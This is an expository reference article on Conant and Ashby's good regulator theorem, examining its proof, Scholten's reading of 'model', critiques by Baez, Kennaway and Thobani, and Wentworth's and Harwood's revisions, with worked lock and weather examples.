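# Scholten's "Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens" and the good regulator theorem

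## What the good regulator theorem says and how it is proved

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby stated and proved it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They used "regulator" to mean anything that responds to a changing system in order to influence the outcome, such as an airport control tower or a brain that keeps an organism alive. Engineers in 1970 already built models of the things they wanted to control, but they regarded these models as optional aids. Conant and Ashby set out to show that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. They concluded that the brain must model its environment if it is to regulate well.

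The theorem became influential in cognitive science but has also drawn much criticism. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, argue that Conant and Ashby do not quite prove what their title claims. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, reports complaints about loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". *Good Regulator Theorems*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, says the theorem "supposedly proves" its slogan, and lists several posts, including an explanation that Alfred Harwood published in November 2024. Daniel L. Scholten's 2010 essay "Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens" takes a more favourable view. The mathematics is short, and most of the disagreement concerns the word "model".

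### Regulation and its parts

Conant and Ashby introduce regulation with a hunter who fires at a pheasant flying past. The angle of the bird's approach, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light vary from one shot to the next. These are the disturbances, D. The system, S, consists of the variables in the dynamics of the shot that lie outside the hunter's brain, namely those of the bird and gun. The regulator, R, consists of the variables inside the brain. S and R together produce an outcome. Z is the set of all possible outcomes, and G is the subset of good ones, in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter is a good regulator if the outcome falls in G whatever the disturbances are.

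Conant and Ashby do not use this definition in their proof, though it is easy to accept. They mention two alternatives. The first applies when outcomes lie on a numerical scale, and counts regulation as successful when the root-mean-square of the outcomes is small enough. The second, which they adopt, counts it as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. They chose entropy because it also works where an observer can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

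Entropy here is Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

The proof needs three further ingredients. The first is a probability distribution p(S), which gives the relative frequency of each state of the system. The second is the regulator's policy p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy may be random, allowing more than one action in the same state. The third is a fixed rule ψ that determines the outcome from the action and the state, so that Z = ψ(R,S). The states and ψ are given in advance, and only the policy can be chosen. Given a policy, the probability of each outcome is the sum of p(s)p(r|s) over all combinations of state s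 and action r that lead to that outcome. A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Z).

### The proof

The whole proof depends on one property of entropy. If two outcomes have probabilities a and b, where a is at least as large as b, then moving a small amount of probability δ from the less likely outcome to the more likely one lowers the entropy. For example, a fair coin becomes easier to predict the more heavily it is loaded toward one side. The entropy's rate of change as δ grows is log₂[(b − δ)/(a + δ)], which is negative because the fraction is less than one. Any other outcomes keep their probabilities, so they do not affect the comparison.

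Now take any optimal policy. Suppose that in some state that sometimes occurs, the policy gives nonzero probability to two actions, r₁ and r₂, which lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Making r₁ slightly more common in that state and r₂ slightly less common moves probability from z₂ to z₁, and the opposite change moves it from z₁ to z₂. At least one of these changes makes the two probabilities more unequal and so lowers the entropy, which is impossible if the policy is optimal. Therefore, in an optimal regulator, all the actions with nonzero probability in a given state lead to the same outcome. This is Conant and Ashby's lemma, and proving it is most of the work of proving the theorem.

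An optimal policy can still be random after this, as long as the randomness doesn't affect the outcome. The last step removes this randomness by choosing one of the possible actions for each state and giving it probability one. The discarded actions all led to the same outcome as the chosen one, so p(Z) and H(Z) do not change. The new policy is therefore a mapping, h, from S to R. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a policy the simplest optimal regulator. Their theorem is that such a mapping links the regulator's actions to the events in the system.

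"Simplest" here means only that the regulator makes no random choices. A lookup table with a million entries counts as simple, while a coin toss between two equivalent actions is, in Conant and Ashby's phrase, "unnecessarily complex". Immediately after the proof, they acknowledge that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (a reguland is the system under regulation), the exceptions being those with surplus randomness. Virgo and colleagues base their criticism on this admission, since the title refers to every good regulator but the theorem covers only some of them. Their objection is correct but fairly mild, because any exception can be turned into a mapping without loss of performance, and it is harder to say what being a mapping means.

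### Three locks and three keys

An example made up for this reference illustrates the parts of the theorem. A person faces one of three locks, each equally likely, and can tell which one it is. The person has three keys, each of which opens exactly one lock. The lock is the state of the system, the choice of key is the regulator's action, and the outcome is either "open" or "shut".

| Policy | Chance that the lock opens | H(Z) in bits | Is it a mapping? |
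|---|---|---|---|
| The same key every time | 1/3 | 0.918 | Yes |
| A key at random | 1/3 | 0.918 | No |
| The matching key | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| One particular wrong key for each lock | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A coin toss between the two wrong keys | 0 | 0 | No |

With a one-third chance of "open" and a two-thirds chance of "shut", the entropy is (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.528 + 0.390 = 0.918. Always using the same key and picking one at random both give this entropy, while matching the key to the lock reduces it to zero.

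A person who always picks a wrong key also regulates perfectly by Conant and Ashby's criterion, because the lock never opens and the outcome is completely predictable. Low entropy is therefore not the same as reaching a goal. Richard Kennaway, the theorem's most persistent critic on LessWrong, makes this complaint in the discussion of a later post by Harwood, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. He says that minimising the entropy of the outcome Z makes its distribution narrow without settling where it should be centred. Harwood replies that low entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal, though not sufficient. This seems a reasonable defence of studying entropy, but in making it Harwood concedes that "good", in the theorem, lacks a large part of its ordinary meaning.

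The final step of the proof deals with cases like the coin toss in the last row. Both keys leave the lock shut, so the toss does not affect the outcome and the entropy is zero. Replacing the toss with a fixed choice of wrong key for each lock gives the policy in the row above.

Using the same key every time, as in the first row, is also a mapping, since it assigns one action to each lock, yet it is a poor policy. The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is a mapping, but not that every mapping is optimal. For three locks and three keys there are 27 mappings, of which nine are optimal: the one that opens every lock and the eight that open none. Conant and Ashby present the theorem as practically useful because a designer who wants the best regulator need only search among mappings. But because poor policies can also be mappings, being a "model" in the theorem's sense does not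 distinguish a good regulator from a bad one.

The example also exposes a gap in the written proof. It has two optimal distributions of outcomes, "always open" and "always shut", but Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal policies produce the same p(Z). They remark that the alternative would complicate the proof without changing it in any essential way. They are right, because the lemma starts with a single optimal policy and derives a contradiction by adjusting that policy. It never compares one optimal policy with another, so the number of optimal distributions does not matter.

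*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a policy sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two actions have different results. Its overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two distributions it would produce if it always took one action or always took the other in that state. Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. At least one of the two fixed choices must therefore give lower entropy than the mixture. In the lock example, a person who tosses a coin each time to choose between the matching key and a wrong one is mixing two policies with zero entropy, and the result has one full bit of entropy, more than any policy in the table.

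### A mapping is less than an isomorphism

In their abstract, Conant and Ashby write that the best and simplest regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, so anyone who knows one side can work out the other. The mapping h in the theorem does not have to be one-to-one, since several states may share an action. Six of the eight policies that never open a lock use the same key for two different locks. One of them uses key 2 on lock 1 and key 1 on the other two locks, so an observer who sees key 1 in use cannot tell which of those two the person is facing.

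In the extreme case, the mapping sends every state to the same action. If the person had a master key that opened all three locks, using it every time would be a deterministic optimal policy with zero entropy. Harwood notes this possibility in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, where he says the function that a good regulator applies could be "very trivial". Such a regulator would satisfy the theorem, but its actions would carry no information about the system.

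Conant and Ashby use "isomorphic" for a relation much weaker than the usual one. They first try to say what a model is, using a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that is accurate only about connections. They find no natural boundary at which a thing stops being a model. They turn to isomorphism for a firmer definition, but find that mathematicians use that word in many ways too. They even remark that almost any assertion, including their own title, can be made true by adjusting the definitions. Their chosen definition applies to a regulator and a system that share an input i. If σ(i) is what the system does with the input and ρ(i) is what the regulator does, then the relation holds when ρ(i) = h[σ(i)] for every i. They call this a type of isomorphism, but h doesn't have to be reversible.

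Virgo and colleagues more accurately describe the intended relation as a homomorphism, a correspondence that may merge distinct states, so that the model behaves like a coarse-grained version of the system. Even this description somewhat overstates what the proof shows. A coarse-grained version of a changing system would normally reproduce roughly how one state follows another, but the proof has only one state, one action and one outcome, with no succession of states.

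### What the setup leaves out

The theorem also assumes that the regulator receives the state exactly, because the policy p(R|S) can prescribe a different action for every state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits. The original theorem does not cover a regulator that receives only the first five. John Wentworth's 2021 revisions remove this assumption. The theorem further assumes that the state and the action together determine the outcome through the rule ψ, without any element of chance. If a gust of wind catches the shot in mid-air, the theorem applies only if S included the gust from the start.

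The proof does not use two of the five sets in the hunting example. It leaves out the disturbances, D, because it starts from the states of the system, whatever caused them. It also leaves out the set of good outcomes, G, which is why the person with the wrong keys can count as an optimal regulator.

The theorem also does not cover learning, although Conant and Ashby present it as a corollary that the brain "must proceed, in learning, by the formation of a model". Their proof takes p(S) and ψ as given and describes the best policy under them, not how a brain or a machine might arrive at that policy. Harwood makes the same distinction for good regulator theorems in general. He adds that such theorems are behavioural, meaning that they constrain the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs but otherwise leave its internal structure open. The corollary therefore goes well beyond the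 theorem, which a brain could satisfy with a set of fixed reflexes.

### Does the theorem cover a thermostat?

The thermostat, the most familiar regulator, may not fit the theorem's setup. Harwood's 2024 explanation uses a thermostat as its standard case. Fluctuations in the outside temperature are the system S, the thermostat measures them and switches the heating accordingly, and the room temperature is the outcome Z. Kennaway objected that ordinary thermostats do not work this way. They measure Z, compare it with the setting on the dial, and have no information about S. He concluded that the theorem does not cover thermostats or any other device that senses the variable it controls.

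Harwood replied that the theorem's causal diagram cannot contain a loop, and that he had meant it to represent a single step in time. One can represent feedback by joining many such steps in a chain. The room's current temperature is the state the thermostat responds to, and the temperature a moment later is the outcome, which becomes the state for the next step.

Kennaway did not accept this. He answered that time is continuous outside digital electronics and that a room thermostat has no time step. In more complicated systems, he argued, the causal relations in the unrolled version may depend on the time step the analyst picks. An unrolled loop also contains an indefinite number of variables, and the only way to reason about them is to use the fact that they repeat, which he saw as reasoning about the loop itself.

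Unrolling does make the thermostat fit the theorem formally, whatever one thinks about continuous time, but the fit has considerable limitations. The weather and the people in the room also affect the next temperature, so the present temperature and the thermostat's action do not determine the outcome on their own. Harwood's generalisation allows for this, but the 1970 theorem does not. In a chain, each outcome also becomes the next state, so the frequencies of the states depend on the policy, whereas Conant and Ashby hold p(S) fixed. The theorem then applies to one step at a time, with the past taken as given. It shows that the best switching rule for that step can be a function of the thermometer reading. But any thermostat that does not switch at random follows such a function, even if it is badly adjusted. Harwood can therefore keep the thermostat within the theorem, but this does not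 affect Kennaway's underlying point that there is no model inside it. When Kennaway later asked for a practical example that the theorem does describe, Harwood called the setup a toy model and said that he could not think of one that would meet all the objections.

Conant and Ashby had considered feedback themselves, under the name of error-controlled regulation. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by generating more heat, but the blood has to cool first. The cow's skin registers a blast of cold air before the blood has cooled, so the nervous system can act on the cause in advance. They regard error control as "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation in the outcome always remains, so the entropy can never reach zero. Most of the paper covers only regulation by cause, but after the proof they state that the theorem applies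 equally well to both kinds, because it does not specify where the regulator's input comes from.

That argument is weaker than it looks. In their account of error control, information about the disturbance reaches the regulator through S, and the policy in the proof also responds to S. But the centre in the cow's brain responds to blood temperature, which is the outcome. The theorem covers the cow only if blood temperature is counted as part of the system at one moment and as the outcome at the next. Harwood proposed the same move for the thermostat, and the same objections apply.

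## Scholten's essay and its account of "model"

Daniel L. Scholten's essay appeared in 2010 on the website of the Good-Regulator Project, which no longer exists. Scholten wrote about what the theorem means, for readers who already knew Conant and Ashby's proof. The mathematical physicist John Baez quoted the essay's central passages in "The Internal Model Principle", which he posted on his blog Azimuth on 27 January 2016.

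Scholten explained the proof in a separate work, "A Primer for Conant and Ashby's Good-Regulator Theorem". Alfred Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), calls it the best explanation he could find, but "really verbose". The primer is 44 pages long, and the first 15 introduce mappings and conditional probability at roughly high-school level. It also works through the calculus behind the property of entropy that the lemma depends on.

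Harwood credits Scholten with an example, probably also from the Primer, of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F (about 177°C). Like the person who always picks a wrong key, the thermostat meets the theorem's criterion, although nobody could use the room. If the example does come from the Primer, Scholten knew that "good" in the theorem does not mean "useful", which matters because he describes regulators in the essay as pursuing goals.

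### Keys, maps, menus and bees

Baez lists five of the essay's examples of models. A key is a model of a lock's keyhole, a street map is a model of a city's streets, and a restaurant menu is a model of the food the restaurant prepares and sells. A honey bee's dance is a model of the location of a source of nectar, and a physicist's understanding of lightning is a mental model of lightning.

These are quite different relations. A street map preserves the layout of the streets, whereas a menu preserves very little about the food beyond its name and price. The bee's dance is a behaviour. Of the five, only the physicist's understanding exists inside someone's head, so only it resembles an internal model.

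The key differs from the other examples because it works by fitting, so nobody needs to read it. Diners use the menu to choose a meal, and other bees use the dance to find nectar. Maps and menus can also be wrong, for example when the kitchen has run out of a dish. A key that does not fit a lock may belong to a different lock, and it is not a mistaken description of the one it was tried in.

The theorem also implies nothing about the shape of a key, although the essay's title suggests that it does. With one lock, the system has only one state, so any fixed choice of key gives a perfectly predictable outcome, even if the key does not fit. The theorem is informative only when a person faces different locks on different occasions, as in the three-lock example. The "model" is then the rule for choosing a key, and the individual keys are just the available actions.

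### Behaviour as the model

Scholten restates the theorem as a claim about agents that pursue goals despite obstacles. He writes that such an agent must behave so reliably and predictably that its behaviour can represent the source of the obstacles. The agent is the regulator, and the source of the obstacles is the system. The model is the agent's behaviour, so the agent need not hold an internal picture of the system.

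This is a fair reading of the original paper. Conant and Ashby explain their result by saying that "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". Wikipedia's *Good regulator theorem* gives a different reading, which it presents as more accurate, that a good regulator must "contain or have access to a model" of the system. The proof doesn't support this reading, because it concerns only which action goes with which state, so Scholten's version is closer to the mathematics.

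Baez found Scholten's summary appealing but said it was not clear that it was true. One good reason for doubt is that a regulator can be reliable without its actions representing the system. If a regulator is reliable, an observer who knows the system's state can predict the regulator's action. For the action to represent the system, an observer who sees the action must be able to learn something about the state. The theorem establishes only that the action can be predicted from the state, because several states may share an action.

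Scholten also presents reliability as a requirement that no agent can avoid, although some optimal regulators make harmless random choices. Conant and Ashby dismiss such regulators as needlessly complex. But Imran Thobani notes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that a deterministic regulator may not be the simplest to build, since removing noise from a device can take extra work.

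*Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), a reply to Baez's post, separates two further questions: whether a regulator has knowledge of a system, and whether that knowledge takes the form of a model. Scholten's restatement treats them as one. A person who reliably picks the right key evidently knows something about locks, but this knowledge could be a memorised list, an understanding of how locks work, or just a habit.

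### Why so few people know the theorem

Scholten thought the theorem deserved to be as famous as Einstein's E = mc², and asked why so few people had heard of it. It is not obscure among researchers, at least, since Harwood counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper. Thobani gives examples from psychology and robotics. One is a 2020 paper of advice for new graduate students in robot learning, which cites the theorem as evidence that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

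Many people cite the theorem, which is puzzling because few explain its proof. Harwood found no explanation in control theory textbooks, though he admits that his search was not exhaustive. He also came across a request for a rigorous proof on Stack Exchange that nobody had answered in five years.

Baez's answer is that the paper is hard to read. He got stuck because Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and do not clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. The paper fits this description. Conant and Ashby distinguish the regulator from the events in it only by the typeface of a capital letter, and they write the composition of functions in three different ways. Before the theorem, they give half a dozen formal definitions of similarity between systems, none of which are needed for the proof. The theorem holds under "very broad conditions" that readers have to find inside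 the proof. These difficulties could easily explain why few people teach the theorem. They may even have increased the paper's citations, since repeating the confident title is easier than checking its claim.

The rival explanation is that the result is trivial. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* was written by a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked. The student asked a friend and a teacher in electrical engineering about the "internal model principle", and neither recognised it. After hearing it explained, the teacher called the result trivial and said that was probably why no one knew about it. A commenter with his own version of the theorem, evidently John Wentworth, wrote that he "totally" endorsed the post's view of the original.

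This is very thin evidence about the theorem's reputation. The student concedes that the sample was skewed, and the name he used belongs to a later family of results in control theory. A useful result also does not usually stay obscure because its proof is easy. Scholten argues that the theorem is important because people use so many models to control things. But the usefulness of maps and menus does not show that the theorem is nontrivial, because a map is not a mapping from states to actions. Whether the theorem is trivial depends on what it requires of a regulator.

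### Baez's reconstruction

Since he could not follow the paper, Baez guessed at the core of the theorem and proposed a version of his own. It leaves out the outcome Z and considers only the system and the regulator. The probabilities of the system's states are fixed, and the regulator's policy determines the joint entropy H(R,S), which measures how spread out the combinations of action and state are. Baez's theorem says that this joint entropy can never be lower than H(S), and that it equals H(S) if the action is a function of the state. This follows from the identity

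H(R,S) = H(S) + H(R|S),

where H(R|S) is the average uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the state. The regulator cannot change H(S). The other term is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the regulator makes no random choices.

Conant and Ashby minimise H(Z) instead. In Thobani's statement of their theorem, the regulator must first be good, meaning that it minimises H(Z), and then minimise H(R|S), which is how he interprets "simplest". Baez's version has only the second requirement, so it reproduces the final step of the 1970 proof, which removes surplus randomness, but not the lemma.

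The three-lock example shows the difference. Each lock is equally likely, so H(S) is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The last column of the table gives the mutual information between action and state, which is the average number of bits an observer learns about the lock from the action. The last two rows extend the example. In one, the person uses the master key every time. In the other, also made up for this reference, the person uses no key and copies the lock's number onto a slip of paper, so the lock stays shut.

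| Policy | H(Z) | H(R,S) | Information about the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching key | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| The same ordinary key every time | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0 |
| A key at random | 0.918 | 3.170 | 0 |
| A coin toss between the two wrong keys | 0 | 2.585 | 0.585 |
| The master key every time | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| Copying the lock's number | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

The two measures of success rank the strategies differently. Using the same ordinary key every time opens the lock only a third of the time, yet it gives the lowest possible joint entropy. The coin toss gives a perfectly predictable outcome but a higher joint entropy. A regulator that ignores the system and always does the same thing satisfies Baez's criterion whatever the system is. His version is clear and correct, but it has even less to do with regulation than the original. It is mainly useful for showing how little the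 word "model" may mean in the theorem. Virgo and colleagues credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not show what its title claims.

### Constant and copying regulators

The master key is a problem for Scholten's slogan, because under the theorem, using the same key every time qualifies as a model of the locks. In a similar example from Thobani, a golfer can point the putter anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees, and the ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, and Thobani sees no interesting sense in which this angle models the hole's location.

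A defender of the theorem could reasonably reply that all models leave things out. A subway map ignores distances because passengers mainly need the connections, and the master key ignores the differences between the locks because none of them matter for opening the door. But a subway map still distinguishes one station from another, while the choice of the master key doesn't distinguish between the locks at all.

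The master key's cuts have to match something that all three locks have in common, so the key could still be a model of the locks in the everyday sense of Scholten's title. But the locksmith put the information about the locks into the key when cutting it, and the theorem takes the available keys as given.

Copying the lock's number raises the opposite problem. The action corresponds one-to-one with the state, so it carries all the information about the state and satisfies even the strict meaning of "isomorphic" that Conant and Ashby used in their abstract. Yet the person does nothing with the number, and the lock would stay shut even if they hadn't copied it. Requiring the action to carry information would therefore exclude the master key but still count a record of the number as a model.

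Thobani reaches a similar conclusion about the internal model principle, which uses a stricter definition of a model than the good regulator theorem. In the version he examines, the controller's states must correspond one-to-one with those of the source of disturbances, and the controller's present state must determine its next one. His first counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring. The spring's length corresponds to the height of the ground under the front wheel, and Thobani stipulates that the ground levels off in a regular way, so that each length determines the next. The spring meets the definition, but only because the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to predict the terrain.

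One could amend the definition to exclude devices that depend on such continuous contact. Thobani's second counterexample is meant to hold even then. High and low waves alternate on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach for good, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock also gives off radiation in a regular pattern that serves as a clock. One can work out the height of every later wave from the rock's location and its clock, so one can group the rock's states to match the waves one-to-one.

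Thobani denies that the rock is a model, partly because nobody could identify these groups without already knowing the waves or storing an infinite list. This is unconvincing for waves that simply alternate, because anyone who could read the elapsed time from the radiation would only need to check whether the number of waves so far was odd or even. His other reason, that the rock does not use this information for anything, is better and also applies to the spring and the slip of paper.

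Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide its actions. This conflicts with the idea that the model is the behaviour. He applies his criticism to a 2020 paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, who read the good regulator theorem much as Scholten does and locate the model in the controller's dynamics, including its actions. He observes that many people want internal models because they let an organism consider the consequences of an action without carrying it out. A model that consists of the actions themselves cannot do this, because it does not exist until the organism has acted.

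Scholten's bee example shows that behaviour can sometimes be a model even by Thobani's standard. The bee's dance carries information about the nectar, and other bees use it to decide where to fly. But the dance is a model because it has this audience, and the theorem does not require a regulator to have one.

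## Wentworth's revisions of the theorem

A regulator can consult a model before it acts only if the model is stored inside it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) looked for conditions under which a regulator must store one. He worked from the 1970 paper and did not discuss Scholten. He argued that Conant and Ashby had proved that an optimal regulator without surplus randomness is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then chooses its action from that state alone. "Equivalent" means that the two take the same actions in the same circumstances, so the actual regulator might act without reconstructing the state.

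Jonas Moss (2022) agreed in *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*. He found the theorem correct but trivial. He thought the claim that optimal action requires a model was false, because a regulator can ignore the state whenever the state makes no difference to the outcome. Wentworth thought the theorem was worth repairing. He made three changes to its setup, and only the last leads to a conclusion about the inside of the regulator.

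### Data instead of the state

The original proof gives the regulator the state S directly, so a regulator that merely copies S counts as a model, which Wentworth called "rather silly". In his first revision, the regulator receives data X instead. He assumes that X determines S, although several values of X may correspond to the same state. The outcome still depends only on the action and the state, so the original proof still works. The conclusion is slightly more substantial, because the regulator's action must be a function of a state it does not receive directly.

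Suppose, for example, that each of the three locks may be on a red door or a blue one. The data consist of the lock and the colour, and the state is the lock alone. Suppose also that two different keys open lock 1, and that the person uses one on red doors and the other on blue doors. The person opens every door and never chooses at random, but the choice of key is not a function of the lock. To exclude this policy, "simplest" has to rule out pointless dependence on the data as well as pointless randomness. This person is a counterexample to Moss's claim that the result holds for all optimal regulators, simple or not.

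The revised theorem therefore requires the simplest optimal regulator to ignore the colour of the door. It can do so with a list of six entries, one for each combination of lock and colour, so it still does not need a separate step to identify the lock.

### Imperfect data and expected utility

Data often leave the state uncertain. To allow for this, Wentworth dropped the assumption that X determines S, and he replaced low entropy with high expected utility as the measure of success. Each outcome z has a utility u(z), and the regulator tries to make the average utility as high as possible. After observing x, the expected utility of an action r is

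Σₛ P(s|x) Σ_z P(z|r,s) u(z).

This formula depends on the observation x only through the posterior, P(s|x). Two observations with the same posterior therefore give every action the same expected utility, so the same actions are best after both. If several actions tie for best, choosing different ones after the two observations would add unnecessary variation, so the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the posterior. When the data determine the state, the posterior assigns probability one to that state, and the result reduces to the previous one.

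The change also brings "good" closer to its ordinary meaning. If an open lock has a higher utility than a shut one, the person who always picks a wrong key is no longer an optimal regulator. But different posteriors may still lead to the same action, and a fixed table that maps observations to actions still satisfies the result.

Wentworth regarded the two measures of success as roughly interchangeable. In the discussion below his post, he proposed turning a utility problem into an entropy problem by subtracting a constant to make every utility negative, then attaching to each outcome a set of coin flips with −u(z) bits of entropy. Worse outcomes have more coin flips, so a regulator that minimises entropy will avoid them. Another reader noticed that the total entropy also includes H(Z), the entropy of the original outcomes, so a regulator might accept worse outcomes because they are more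 predictable. The reader's correction cancels H(Z), but it makes the utilities depend on the policy. With finitely many states, actions and outcomes, a simpler remedy is to multiply all the utilities by a constant large enough that the entropy of the coin flips outweighs H(Z).

Either way, the coin flips make the outcome partly random even when the state and the action are fixed. Conant and Ashby's proof does not allow this, as Wentworth acknowledged.

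### Harwood's version for entropy

Wentworth was not sure whether the posterior result holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. Expected utility can be maximised separately for each observation, but entropy can't be minimised that way. Suppose a person always opens lock 1 and always leaves lock 2 shut. The outcome is certain for each lock, but if the two locks are equally likely, the overall entropy is one bit. The best action after one observation therefore depends on what the regulator does after the others.

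In January 2025, Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold. He applies his concavity argument to one observation at a time, keeping the policy for the others fixed. This shows that an optimal regulator can randomise only between actions that produce the same distribution of outcomes. The proof also covers Wentworth's coin flips, because it allows the outcome to be partly random.

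The remaining step concerns two observations, x₁ and x₂, that have the same posterior. Suppose the regulator takes action r₁ after x₁ and r₂ after x₂. Because the posteriors match, the outcome has the same distribution as if the regulator had tossed a weighted coin to choose between r₁ and r₂. If the two actions produce different distributions of outcomes, using one of them after both observations would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. If they produce the same distribution, taking different actions adds unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes the same action after both observations.

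This settles Wentworth's question. The interaction between observations that worried him is real, but it affects only which function of the posterior is best. A regulator that maximises utility can find its best action from the posterior alone, whereas one that minimises entropy must also account for how often each observation occurs. Harwood adds that the regulator need not hold or update any beliefs. The posterior in his theorem is just a conditional distribution, which an outside observer could calculate.

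### A summary stored for later

Wentworth's third revision, which later writers call the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, introduces memory. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and loses access to X. It then receives Y, which is independent of X and determines which of several decision problems the regulator faces. It must choose its action using only M and Y. Wentworth asks what M must contain if it is the smallest summary that still allows the best decision in every problem.

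Write qₓ for the posterior after observation x, and V_y(r,s) for the expected utility of action r in state s when the problem is y. The best action maximises

Σₛ qₓ(s) V_y(r,s).

Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is always a single best action. A strategy is a list of the actions the regulator would take in each possible problem.

If two observations have the same posterior, the sum above is the same for every action in every problem, so the best strategy is the same too. The converse requires the set of problems to be sufficiently rich, meaning that for any two different posteriors that can occur, the best actions differ in at least one problem. Observations with different posteriors then require different strategies.

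The regulator acts on M and Y alone, so it uses the same strategy for any two observations that produce the same M. If the regulator is optimal and the problems are rich, those observations must have the same posterior. The same strategy is optimal for observations with the same posterior, so the smallest M does not distinguish between them. The smallest M therefore has exactly one value for each posterior.

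The proof is short partly because the richness condition nearly restates the converse it supports, so the important question is whether the condition is plausible. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a LessWrong post about when different agents would store the same information, shows that for any two different posteriors p and q, there is a problem in which they lead to different best actions. The problem is a choice between two actions. In state s, the first has payoff p(s)/‖p‖ and the second has payoff q(s)/‖q‖, where ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Under p, the first action has an expected payoff of ‖p‖ and the second has p·q/‖q‖, which is smaller by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under q, the second action is better for the same reason. But a particular regulator may never face a problem that separates p from q.

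### A forecast and two jobs

An example made up for this reference shows how the later problems determine what M must contain. In the morning, a bookseller reads a barometer that has four equally likely values, writes a note, and then forgets the reading. Later, a partner asks the bookseller to decide whether to do one of two jobs. Bringing in the washing takes 1 unit of effort, and wet washing is as bad as 2 units of effort, so the job is worth doing if the chance of rain is above 0.5. Covering the books on an outdoor stall also takes 1 unit, but wet books are as bad as 5, so this job is worth doing if the chance is above 0.2.

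| Reading | Chance of rain | Washing | Books | Note for washing only | Note for both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Leave | Leave | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | Leave | Leave | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | Leave | Cover | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.8 | Bring in | Cover | 2 | 3 |

If the partner asks only about the washing, the note needs two values, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Its entropy is (3/4) log₂ (4/3) + (1/4) log₂ 4 ≈ 0.811 bits. The note is the same for a 10% chance of rain as for a 30% chance, so it does not contain the posterior.

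If the partner may ask about either job, the note has to separate reading C from A and B. The note then has three values, one for each posterior, as Wentworth's theorem requires. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Recording the reading itself would take 2 bits, but the extra half bit would only distinguish A from B, and the chance of rain is the same for both.

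### How much depends on the assumptions

Wentworth says that a regulator should use a model internally under four conditions: it needs to make optimal decisions, its information arrives in stages, it has reason to store as little information as possible, and later information can determine which of many different problems it must solve. The example shows what each condition contributes.

If there is no penalty for storing information, the bookseller can write down the full reading. The note is then enough to work out the posterior, but it is only a record of the data, like the copied lock number. Optimal decisions in a rich set of problems therefore require M to contain at least the posterior, and a penalty on storage keeps it from containing anything more.

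Richness depends on how the problems differ, not on how many there are. A third job worth doing when the chance of rain is above 60% would not add richness, because it divides the four readings the same way the washing does. But a single problem can be rich enough if it has enough actions. If the partner always asks about both jobs at once, the three posteriors call for three different combinations of actions, so the smallest note again has three values.

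The assumption of a single best action is the easiest to remove. If two actions tie, an optimal regulator could respond differently to two observations with the same posterior, but it would have to store extra information. Wentworth says that turning this argument into a full proof takes some effort. A stronger richness condition avoids most of that effort. It requires that for any two different posteriors, there is a problem in which no action is optimal under both. If a regulator had the same M after two observations with different posteriors, it would behave identically in that problem, so it would fail to be optimal after at least one of them.

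Exact optimality matters much more. If the partner is equally likely to ask about either job, the bookseller's average cost is 0.625 with the three-valued note and 0.675 with the best two-valued note, which groups A with B and C with D. A bookseller who would accept an 8% higher cost to save half a bit would therefore stop recording the posterior. The two-valued note for the washing alone instead grouped C with A and B.

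When memory is too small for optimal decisions, the best summaries of different sizes can be unrelated. *Natural Abstraction* gives an example in which the environment has two independent features, one with four possible values and one with five. An agent can reach any outcome it chooses by matching its action to either feature, but actions that rely on the four-valued feature fail 1% of the time. An agent with room for only four values should record the four-valued feature. If its memory grew to hold five, it should discard that feature and record only the other one.

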